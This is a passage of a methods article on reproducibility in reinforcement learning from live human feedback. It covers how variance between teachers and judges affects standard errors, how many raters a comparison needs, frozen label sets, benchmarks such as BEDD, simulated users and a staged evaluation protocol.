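In BASALT, a laboratory could at least show new judges the same videos. With a live teacher, another laboratory can expect to reproduce at most the conclusion, because the teacher's answers change what the learner does next, and one different answer early in training can lead to different clips for the rest of the run.

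Even if a laboratory hired the same teachers again, their feedback would differ. Yu and colleagues had 90 people rate 100 clips of a robot arm trying to press a button, then showed them the same clips again without telling them. Half the participants rated each clip "good" or "bad" and repeated their answer 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random answers split evenly between the two. The other half rated each clip from 0 to 10. They gave the same number 25% of the time and came within two points 78% of the time.

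Laboratories also need a rule for deciding whether two studies reached the same conclusion. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for rankings of translation systems. Given two studies with the same design, the ranking is stable if every pair of systems with a statistically significant difference in the first study is in the same order in the second. For example, if A significantly beats B and C significantly beats D in the first study, a repeat that puts D above C fails even if it puts A above B. The stable ranking probability is the share of repeats that succeed. Differences that were not significant in the first study can reverse without counting as a failure, which is sensible because nobody had drawn a conclusion from them.

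### Teachers as a source of variation

Researchers run an algorithm with several seeds because a single run may be lucky. A single teacher may be unusual in the same way. Suppose that when teacher i trains a learner for the jth time, the final score is:

score = μ + t_i + e_ij

Here μ is the average over all the teachers and runs a laboratory might have had. The term t_i is how far teacher i's learners tend to fall above or below that average, with standard deviation τ across teachers. The term e_ij is the chance variation in the individual run, with standard deviation σ.

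A laboratory that hires m teachers for n runs each averages over m values of t and mn values of e. Averaging independent values divides their variance by how many there are, so the two variances are τ²/m and σ²/(mn). Adding them and taking the square root gives the uncertainty of the laboratory's average:

standard error = √(τ²/m + σ²/(mn))

All of one teacher's runs contain the same t, so extra runs by that teacher do not reduce the τ term. If τ and σ are both 10 points, the standard error is √(100 + 10), or 10.5, for ten runs by one teacher and √(10 + 10), or 4.5, for one run by each of ten teachers. A thousand runs by one teacher would still leave the standard error just above 10.

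The table shows four ways to arrange ten runs of 2.5 hours. It allows half an hour to instruct each teacher, the maximum under BASALT's rules.

| Teachers | Runs per teacher | Standard error | Hours of teaching and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.5 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.7 | 26 |
| 5 | 2 | 5.5 | 27.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.5 | 30 |

Hiring ten teachers instead of one cuts the standard error by more than half and takes 18% more time, plus the extra recruitment. Reducing it further, to 2 points, would take 50 teachers with one run each for every algorithm and task. In the illustrative budget, that comes to 1,000 hours and $20,000, excluding instruction.

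Having the same teacher train both algorithms only partly removes the teacher's effect from a comparison. A generally good teacher would raise both scores equally, but some people may suit one algorithm better than the other. Taylor and colleagues cite research in which roboticists and other people differed significantly in how they taught robots through a keyboard, and this affected the performance of some algorithms.

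Suppose half of the teacher variance, 50 out of 100, is specific to the algorithm. If one teacher trains each of two algorithms ten times, the standard error of the difference between the algorithms is √(2 × 50 + 2 × 100/10), or 11.0. If ten teachers each train both algorithms once, it is √((2 × 50 + 2 × 100)/10), or 5.5. Half of the teachers should start with one algorithm and half with the other, because people's standards change over time. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, 48 of the 90 participants gave clearly higher ratings on average the second time they saw the same clips.

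Evidence on the real size of τ is limited and mixed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (2020), agents trained by eleven different people behaved alike. In GUIDE, however, people who did well on cognitive tests trained better agents.

*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared teachers with and without a computer science background and found no significant difference. On a task where the learner swings a pendulum upright, learners scored 642 ± 238 when their teachers had this background and 328 ± 408 when they didn't (95% margins). These margins are too wide to rule out a large difference.

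The same arithmetic applies to other kinds of measurement. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) examined attempts to measure AI models' preferences with several instruments. With one instrument, projected reliability never rose above 0.11 (where 1 is perfectly reliable) for any of the listed numbers of repeats. Reaching 0.80 would take many more instruments than researchers have built.

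### How many judges a comparison needs

The most detailed work on how many people to hire concerns judges, not teachers. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, asked how a benchmark with a fixed total of N × K ratings should trade off the number of items (N) against the number of ratings per item (K).

They built a simulator from datasets in which several people had rated each item, for example for toxicity. It generates human ratings and the answers of two AI systems. System A answers the way people do, and system B does the same with random errors added. A is better by construction, so a good evaluation should rank it higher. The researchers looked for the smallest budget at which the difference between the systems became statistically significant (p ≤ 0.05). They used several metrics, including how often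 a system matched the majority's answer and how closely it matched the full spread of people's answers, measured by total variation. The table gives the results for one error level.

| Items | Majority answer: total ratings | Per item | Spread of answers: total ratings | Per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
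| Offensive text, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For every dataset, at least one scoring method needed no more than 1,000 ratings. The best arrangement nearly always had more than ten ratings per item, well above the usual one to five. But when the score was based on matching the majority's answer, one or two ratings per item worked best on four of the five datasets in the table.

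The low totals depend on how the simulator adds errors. In the last row, 250 ratings at 240 per item cover about one tweet. A single tweet can reveal the weaker system only if that system's errors are much the same on every tweet. A real agent may do well in most situations and fail in a few, and judges will miss those failures unless the benchmark includes enough situations. Pandita and colleagues did not try other kinds of error, and they could not afford to collect new ratings to check the simulation.

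An earlier study by the same group, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), reported much larger numbers. With 1,000 items, a significant result on one measure required at least 25 ratings per item, or 25,000 in total. The number rises when the two systems are closer in quality, so no single figure suits every benchmark.

A statistically significant result may also fail to replicate. If a study only just reaches p = 0.05 and the true difference equals the measured one, an identical new study has about a 50% chance of reaching significance.

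These simulations treated every rating as coming from a new person. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) instead tracked which person gave each rating. In a dataset where the same people rated comments in batches of 20, the budget needed for a significant result on majority answers rose from 500 to 2,500. This is the judges' version of the τ term, because a harsh person's 20 ratings all share the same harshness. Most public datasets can't be checked this way because they don't show which ratings came from the same person.

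Riley and colleagues made a different recommendation about ratings per item. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated passages from 13 professional translators, then simulated repeated studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. For a fixed budget, system rankings were most stable when each item received one rating, all raters had equal workloads, and the same rater judged every system's version of a given text. This fits the majority-answer results in *Forest vs Tree*, since Riley and colleagues also ranked systems by a single average score. However, their simulated studies all drew on the same six or seven translators per language, so they don't show whether a different group would produce the same rankings.

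None of these numbers applies directly to teachers, because a judge can give dozens of usable ratings in an hour, while a teacher in the illustrative budget takes 2.5 hours to train one learner. A thousand training runs would take 2,500 hours and cost $50,000. The advice to have the same rater assess every system does apply, since it is the same idea as having each teacher train both algorithms.

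### Repeats with new people

Laboratories have repeated judging experiments more often than teaching experiments. In the ReproHum project, partner laboratories rerun published human evaluations of language software. One project report, *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), describes widespread trouble reproducing earlier results and lists vague criteria and poorly trained evaluators among the flaws of such evaluations. Suitable evaluators can also be hard to find. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) repeated an experiment on translation from English into Chinese and German, but covered only German because of the availability of skilled annotators.

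*Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) describes designs that a benchmark for teaching could copy. Researchers ran some labelling tasks three times, at least three months apart, with the same requirements for raters. They ran another task, on facial expressions, with a different group each time, including people from Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest. Repeating a task over time and across cities shows whether the result lasts and whether it depends on who the raters are.

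Rahtz independently reproduced Christiano and colleagues' method for training from human feedback. The work took eight months of spare time instead of the expected three, and about $850 of computing. Of the three milestones listed on the project's page, *learning from human preferences*, moving a dot to the middle of a square and playing Pong used synthetic preferences, and only the racing game Enduro used human ones. The reproduction shows that someone else can make the method work, but it gives little evidence about whether the original results depended on the particular people who gave the feedback.

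No second laboratory seems to have repeated a whole live-teaching benchmark with new teachers. BASALT's plan to retrain the top entries with hired contractors came closest, but it was only a check for cheating, and none of the top teams in 2021 had used live feedback.

### What frozen data can fix

If every laboratory uses the same published set of human labels, differences between teachers can't cause differences between laboratories, and no laboratory has to recruit its own teachers. This makes it easier to check another laboratory's result on the same labels. Results can still differ, though, because the code and its settings can differ.

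Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's 2019 work on training language models from human preferences. The team got nearly identical learning curves, but only after matching many small details of the original code. For example, the code kept generating text after the model had signalled the end of its answer. It also rescaled the model's outputs. In an informal test without this step, the model moved away from its starting point faster than expected and performed worse.

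Some of OpenAI's original data had been lost or damaged, so Hugging Face used similar datasets instead. OpenAI's old code ran only on a machine with eight graphics processors of one type and memory size.

Rahtz had similar trouble with the simplest of the three tasks, moving the dot. Settings that had seemed fine succeeded in only one of three reruns with different seeds. Fixing a bug in the reward model made training fail completely, although the model's accuracy looked unchanged. Differences in code may also explain why Kim et al. and Luu et al. got opposite results when they compared human and scripted labels on the same Hopper dataset.

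Recorded labels also preserve the views of the people who gave them. Yu and colleagues compared people who had rated identical clips. When they rated clips as "good" or "bad", the average participant's ratings differed significantly from those of 58% of the others. When they gave scores from 0 to 10, the figure was 84%. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a language study in which researchers and paid freelancers agreed on 38% of sentiment judgements and 46% of summary judgements. The researchers agreed with one another only 60% of the time on a small sample. A dataset labelled by the researchers could therefore favour a different method from one labelled by freelancers.

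A dataset labelled by one person fixes t in the standard error formula at the same value for every laboratory. A pooled dataset averages over its labellers, but that average is also fixed. If the labels happen to favour method A over method B by 10 points, every laboratory that reruns the experiment will find the same 10-point advantage, which may not hold for people in general.

Overfitting makes this worse, because a reward model can memorise the labels it trains on. *Command A* (2025), a report on the language model of the same name, describes reward models whose performance collapsed on a second pass through the same preference data, so the developers used each part of the data only once. OpenAI's 2019 team, which had about 5,000 labels for one of its tasks, also made only one pass for fear of overfitting. A laboratory can detect overfitting by testing the reward model on labels held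 out from training.

Researchers can also overfit by choosing whatever works best on a familiar dataset, and this is harder to notice. Suppose 20 settings of an algorithm work equally well with people in general, but quirks of the frozen labels shift each setting's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the shifts follow a bell curve, the highest of the 20 scores will be on average 1.87 standard deviations, or about 9 points, above the mean. Other laboratories will reproduce this advantage if they use the same labels. It would disappear with new teachers, or with a second set of labels that the benchmark's organisers had collected from different people and kept private.

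### What a live study needs to publish

Kaufmann and colleagues found that many papers don't even mention who gave the feedback. For another laboratory to repeat a live study with new teachers, the original researchers would need to publish at least the following:

- How many people taught, how the researchers recruited and paid them, what relevant experience they had, and whether any of them worked on the project.
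- Who dropped out and whom the researchers excluded. *InterPReT* removed a participant more than three standard deviations from the mean. This may have been reasonable, but removing extreme teachers also makes τ look smaller.
- The exact instructions, examples and practice tasks, including what teachers should do when they have no opinion. In the Pac-Man experiment, the instruction about silence changed the results.
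- The interface and its code, including the order in which it shows the two clips, because some people tend to choose whatever they saw first or last.
- Every clip and answer, with the time of each and an anonymous code that stays the same for each teacher.
- The total hours of teaching and waiting, and when in the training run the teachers were available.
- Saved copies of the learner from different points in training, so that others can check whether teachers changed their standards as it improved.
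- The number of settings the researchers tried, and whose feedback they used to choose between them.
- The training code, seeds, software versions and hardware.
- The score of every run, listed by teacher, so that others can estimate τ and σ. This requires at least some teachers to train more than one learner with the same algorithm.

Teachers have to consent to the release of their answers, so researchers need to include this in the ethics application before the study begins. BASALT required entrants whose code used live feedback to supply instructions for the teachers and estimate the hours of work. All entrants had to make their code public.

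Another laboratory with a complete record could replay the stored answers as long as its learner produced the same clips. Once a difference in software or hardware led to a new clip, the record would have no answer for it, and the laboratory would need its own teachers.

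## Designs that combine live, recorded and scripted feedback

Researchers who need live feedback from people for one part of an experiment can use recorded or scripted feedback for the rest. Every combination avoids some weaknesses of relying on a single source but keeps others.

### BEDD and its stored opponents

The BASALT organisers turned their 2022 contest into a lasting benchmark, which Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) describe in *BEDD*. For training, it supplies 13,928 videos of people doing the four Minecraft tasks, with every key press and mouse movement recorded. The videos total 361 hours, less than the 600 hours reported for the contest. For scoring, it supplies 3,049 comparisons among 17 agents: the entries of the top 13 teams, the imitation baseline, an agent that acts at random and two human players. The comparisons took 65 people 273 hours and cost $14,849.

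A team runs its new agent in eleven fixed Minecraft worlds per task. Judges then watch a video of each run beside a stored video of an older agent in the same world, and TrueSkill ranks the new agent based on their judgments. The rules require human judges for the final evaluation.

Reusing the stored comparisons avoids most of the judging. Each comparison involves two agents, so an old agent took part in about 359 on average. If a new agent needs as many comparisons, judging it would take about 32 hours and cost about $1,750 at the same rates. Judging all 18 agents from scratch would take about 305 hours and cost about $16,600. Fixed opponents also make scores from different years comparable, which the two contests' scores were not.

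Some weaknesses remain. The eleven worlds are public, so a team can tune its agent to them. The judges also change, and if next year's judges care more about a house's looks than the 2022 judges did, they will hold the new agent to a different standard from the old agents. A laboratory could check for this by having its judges repeat 100 of the stored comparisons, which would take about nine hours.

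BEDD requires live judges but supplies no teacher, so it tests learning from demonstrations. Its videos show people playing, not reacting to a learner, and its example code trains an agent by imitation. A team could fit a reward model to the 3,049 comparisons, as Milani and colleagues suggest, but those are recorded judgements of other agents. BEDD also has a scripted part for quick tests, a fifth task (making a diamond shovel) with a reward function. A team may still hire live teachers but, as in the contests, no one could tell from its score whether they helped.

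### Advice given after the fact

*Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, 2022) compared advice given in real time with advice given in hindsight, which would be easier to organise because the teacher doesn't have to be present while the learner acts. The comparison used three simulated settings: a point moving through a maze, a four-legged robot walking through a maze, and BabyAI, a grid of rooms with doors, keys and balls. The advice was a waypoint, the place the learner should go next, given relative to its current position.

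In all three settings, one policy first learns to follow waypoints on practice tasks. The aim is then to teach a new task to a second policy, which will have to manage without advice. With real-time advice, the coach guides the first policy through the new task, and the second policy imitates the result. With hindsight advice, the steps are:

1. The second policy attempts the task alone, badly at first.
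2. The coach looks at the attempt afterwards and supplies waypoints for several points along it.
3. The first policy works out which action it would have taken at each step, given those waypoints.
4. The second policy learns to imitate these actions and tries again.

Hindsight advice matched or beat real-time advice in both mazes but did worse in BabyAI. These results come from learning curves averaged over three seeds, with no table of final scores. The coach was apparently a program, because the experiments with human coaches are separate. The human experiments used real-time advice and had only two or three runs per condition, each with 30 minutes of human time.

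The comparison also changes two things at once, because hindsight advice both comes later and concerns a different policy's behaviour. The second policy gets corrections for its own mistakes, which should help, but if it never picks up the key, the coach has no attempt at the locked door to correct. That might explain the result in BabyAI, where tasks have several stages, although the first policy also followed waypoints less reliably there. A program also has no reaction time, so the experiment leaves out one of the main reasons people might do better in hindsight.

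Hindsight advice is still live feedback. It frees the teacher from watching every moment, but the laboratory needs people again for every run.

### How Pref-GUIDE reuses live ratings

*Pref-GUIDE* took all its feedback from the GUIDE study, in which 50 people each gave ratings for five minutes in bowling and ten minutes in each maze game. It restarted the learners from copies saved when those people stopped. The experiment therefore tests how well a laboratory can use ratings after the people who gave them have left.

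The method turns ratings into preferences by comparing short clips within a window of ten consecutive ratings, or five seconds. Each window gives 45 pairs, and in each pair the clip with the higher rating is preferred. If the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair is a tie. On GUIDE's scale from −1 to 1, 0.60 and 0.55 are a tie, while 0.60 beats 0.30. The method then trains a separate reward model for each person on these pairs, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

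A second version pools the 50 people. Every person's reward model votes on every pair, with a tie counting as half a vote:

share for clip A = (votes for A + ½ × ties) / 50

If 30 models prefer A, 10 prefer B and 10 call a tie, A's share is 0.70. A final reward model learns from these shares, so a narrow majority counts as weaker evidence than a unanimous vote.

The learners trained for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the maze games, with five seeds. Individual reward models beat GUIDE's original network in all three games for the 15 people with the best cognitive test scores, but fell slightly below it in the treasure game when all 50 people were included. The pooled version did best in every game for both groups, and it beat a detailed reward written by experts in the two maze games. Training one model on everybody's pairs worked better in bowling but worse in the mazes.

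Pooling also nearly removed the gap between the top 15 and the whole group. That may be partly because all 50 models vote, no matter whose learner is being trained. Still, pooling makes the result depend less on who did the teaching. The drawbacks are that a laboratory needs many teachers to begin with and that nobody rates anything the learner does in the last 15 or 50 minutes.

### Where fitted stand-ins fail

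A model fitted to people's feedback must extrapolate to behaviour that the feedback did not cover. Suppose people watching the treasure game approve whenever the agent enters new ground, and no agent finds a direct route while they are watching. The model may keep rewarding new ground after the learner finds the direct route, and so draw it away from that better route. A person would see the improvement and change the ratings.

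Pooling the models' votes doesn't solve this. If 50 models each rank a pair correctly 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right more than 99% of the time. But if none of the 50 people saw a direct route, their models may all make the same mistake, and the majority would then be little more accurate than a single model.

A benchmark in which an AI system plays a card game with stand-ins for people had to deal with the same problem. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, used Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. The stand-ins are partners, not teachers. They first learned to imitate people from 147,621 recorded games. Imitation alone copes poorly with situations missing from the record, so the researchers added practice games with this training loss:

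loss = (1 − λ) × loss from the game + λ × distance from the imitated play

The setting λ controls how closely the stand-in must keep to human style. Practice makes the stand-in a more competent partner in unfamiliar situations, but not necessarily a more human one. In those situations, the first term rewards high scores, and the second rewards similarity to an imitator that is itself extrapolating. The researchers checked the stand-ins against recorded human games and the imitators, but neither shows what a person would do in situations that the recorded players never reached.

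To guard against overfitting, the benchmark keeps the stand-ins on its own server, requires teams to register their experiments in advance and gives them 1,000 games per evaluation. Teams can download only 3,079 human games for training. All the games come from one website whose players share a family of conventions, so a good score may not carry over to play with people who don't know those conventions.

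Simulated users that haven't been fitted to human data can be worse. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) tested one AI assistant on 90 episodes of a cooking simulation, changing the language model that played the user. The assistant finished in time in 28.9% of episodes with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the user and 2.2% with Qwen3.8-27B. A score from such a benchmark therefore depends on both the assistant and the simulated user. Because the test included only one assistant, it can't show whether changing the user would also change how assistants rank.

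In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant in conversation with different simulated users, using the same AI judges to supply the rewards. One was a language model told to play a user, and another was a model trained on real users' messages. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the model of real users won 58%. Both assistants had earned higher rewards during training, but the first one's gains did not carry over to people.

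### A staged protocol

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recommends simulated oracles for the early stages of a project, with the warning that people can give different results. A laboratory can act on both points by using the cheap sources to narrow the field and the expensive one to confirm the result:

1. **Develop on scripted oracles.** Try many methods and settings with several unlike oracles, for example one with random mistakes, one whose mistakes fall on similar clips and one that returns advantages. Keep any method that does well with at least one of them.
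2. **Check on recorded human labels.** Choose settings on one set of labels and score the methods on labels from different people. Include a constant reward, to see whether the labels matter at all.
3. **Confirm with live teachers.** Freeze the settings of a few finalists and have every teacher train each of them, in varying order. Add a learner with no feedback, and hire separate judges if the task has no reward function.

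In the illustrative budget, testing 20 settings of two algorithms with live teachers costs $80,000. Testing three finalists on the same four tasks, with ten teachers each and 2.5 hours per run, takes 300 hours and costs $6,000. The recorded labels add about $440.

The last stage also measures how large an improvement is. The assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with the fitted user beat the untrained one 68% of the time on a stored set of real conversations scored by AI judges. It won only 58% of the time with live people, so the stored test overstated the improvement.

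### Correcting many simulated runs with a few live ones

A laboratory doesn't have to discard its simulated results once live ones arrive. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combined a few trials on a real robot with many in simulation, using a method called prediction-powered inference. Applied to teaching, it works like this:

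corrected average = simulated average on all tasks + average of (live score − simulated score) on tasks with both

Suppose a benchmark has 500 mazes. A simulated teacher trains a learner on each, and the learners succeed 70% of the time on average. Live teachers then train learners on 50 mazes drawn at random. On those 50, the success rate is 60% with live teachers and 72% with the simulated one:

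0.70 + (0.60 − 0.72) = 0.58

The estimate is 58% rather than 60% because the 50 mazes were slightly easier than the rest, as the simulated scores show. The mazes have to be drawn at random, because a correction based on 50 simple mazes would be right only for simple mazes. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) likewise uses a random subset of environments for the real trials in a robot benchmark.

The gain in precision depends on how strongly live and simulated scores correlate across mazes. The figures in the table are based on an assumed standard deviation of 20 percentage points for both. The mean score from the 50 live runs alone would have a standard error of 2.8 points.

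| Correlation between live and simulated scores | Standard error after correction | Live runs that would be as precise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.9 points | 109 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 points | 50 |
| 0 | 3.9 points | 26 |

Below a correlation of 0.5, the correction makes the estimate worse. A refinement avoids this by giving the simulated scores less weight when they predict the live ones poorly. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) shows that, with the best weight, the share of human labels saved equals the correlation squared, so a correlation of 0.8 saves 64%.

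Savings in practice have been smaller. In one study that compared language models, using AI judges reduced the human labels needed by at most 12.2%, or 24.8% after further training on human judgements, which correspond to correlations of about 0.35 and 0.5. Badithela and colleagues, with 60 real trials, saved more than 25% of the robot trials at a correlation of 0.72 and more than 20% at 0.59. In a third test, the correlation was −0.05 and simulation saved no trials.

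No benchmark seems to have applied the method to live teachers yet. The correlation between live and simulated runs would probably be low, because a live run also depends on who taught and on chance events that the simulated run doesn't share. Averaging several live runs per maze would raise the correlation, but would take the hours that the method is meant to save.

### Finalists chosen by a misleading oracle

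The correction repairs the scores of methods that had live runs. It can't rescue a method that the oracle eliminated earlier. Suppose a laboratory tests three methods with an oracle and sends the best two to live teachers:

| Method | Score with the oracle | True score with people | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | About 60 |
| B | 75 | 62 | About 62 |
| C | 55 | 78 | None |

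The laboratory correctly learns that the oracle made A and B look better than they are, and it chooses B. More live runs of A and B would make both estimates more precise but would not show that C is better. Applying the average correction for A and B, −16.5 points, to C would make matters worse by lowering C's estimate to 38.5.

On one Hopper dataset, an oracle would have eliminated Kim and colleagues' Preference Transformer in this way, although it did best with human labels.

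Checking that the simulated teacher resembles people is only a partial safeguard. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, spoiled a simulated user in ten ways, then applied the checks from three earlier studies. Each set of checks detected five or six of the ten faults. None detected a user who favoured one agent, although this bias changed the agents' ranking, and the checks' combined scores were higher for users told to approve broken work. The researchers' own checks caught all ten faults, but were designed after these gaps had been seen. The researchers also tested six simulators on 351 real sessions, and the simulator that best reproduced a reference ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like the original users.

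It is safer to choose finalists with several different simulated users and keep the winner from each. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with role-playing simulated users did much worse when tested with the fitted one, so switching simulated users exposed the problem before any person was involved. A laboratory can also give each rejected method one live run. This is practical at 2.5 hours per run, though a single run will reveal only a large mistake.

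### Research questions and the cheapest adequate design

| Research question | Least costly adequate design | Why something cheaper isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Does the method work at all, and how does a given rate of wrong answers affect it? | Scripted oracles with adjustable flaws | Human labels cost more, and their error rate is unknown |
| Which reward model or offline algorithm makes the best use of human answers? | Recorded labels, a second set from other people and a constant-reward baseline | An oracle's labels can suit one reward model by design |
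| How well can agents learn a task with no reward function from demonstrations? | Recorded demonstrations, with live judges and stored opponents, as in BEDD | A program can't judge the result |
| Can the method learn from teachers who adapt to it? | Several adaptive oracles, then live teachers if the oracles disagree | Recorded answers don't change with the learner |
| Can teachers give their feedback later instead of in real time? | The same people teaching the same learner both ways, with a count of their minutes | A program has no reaction time and doesn't get tired |
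| Can an agent cooperate with people it hasn't met? | Fitted stand-ins on a private server, plus a small live sample | Stand-ins may not behave like people in new situations |
| How well does one chosen method do with people on average? | Many simulated runs, corrected by a random live sample | Simulated runs alone may be biased. If the correlation is low, only live runs help |
| Which of many methods works best with people? | The staged protocol, with finalists from several unlike stand-ins | A single oracle may eliminate the best method |
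| Does live feedback improve an agent? | The same agent trained with and without live teachers, several times each | Without the second group, the score may come from the rest of the system |
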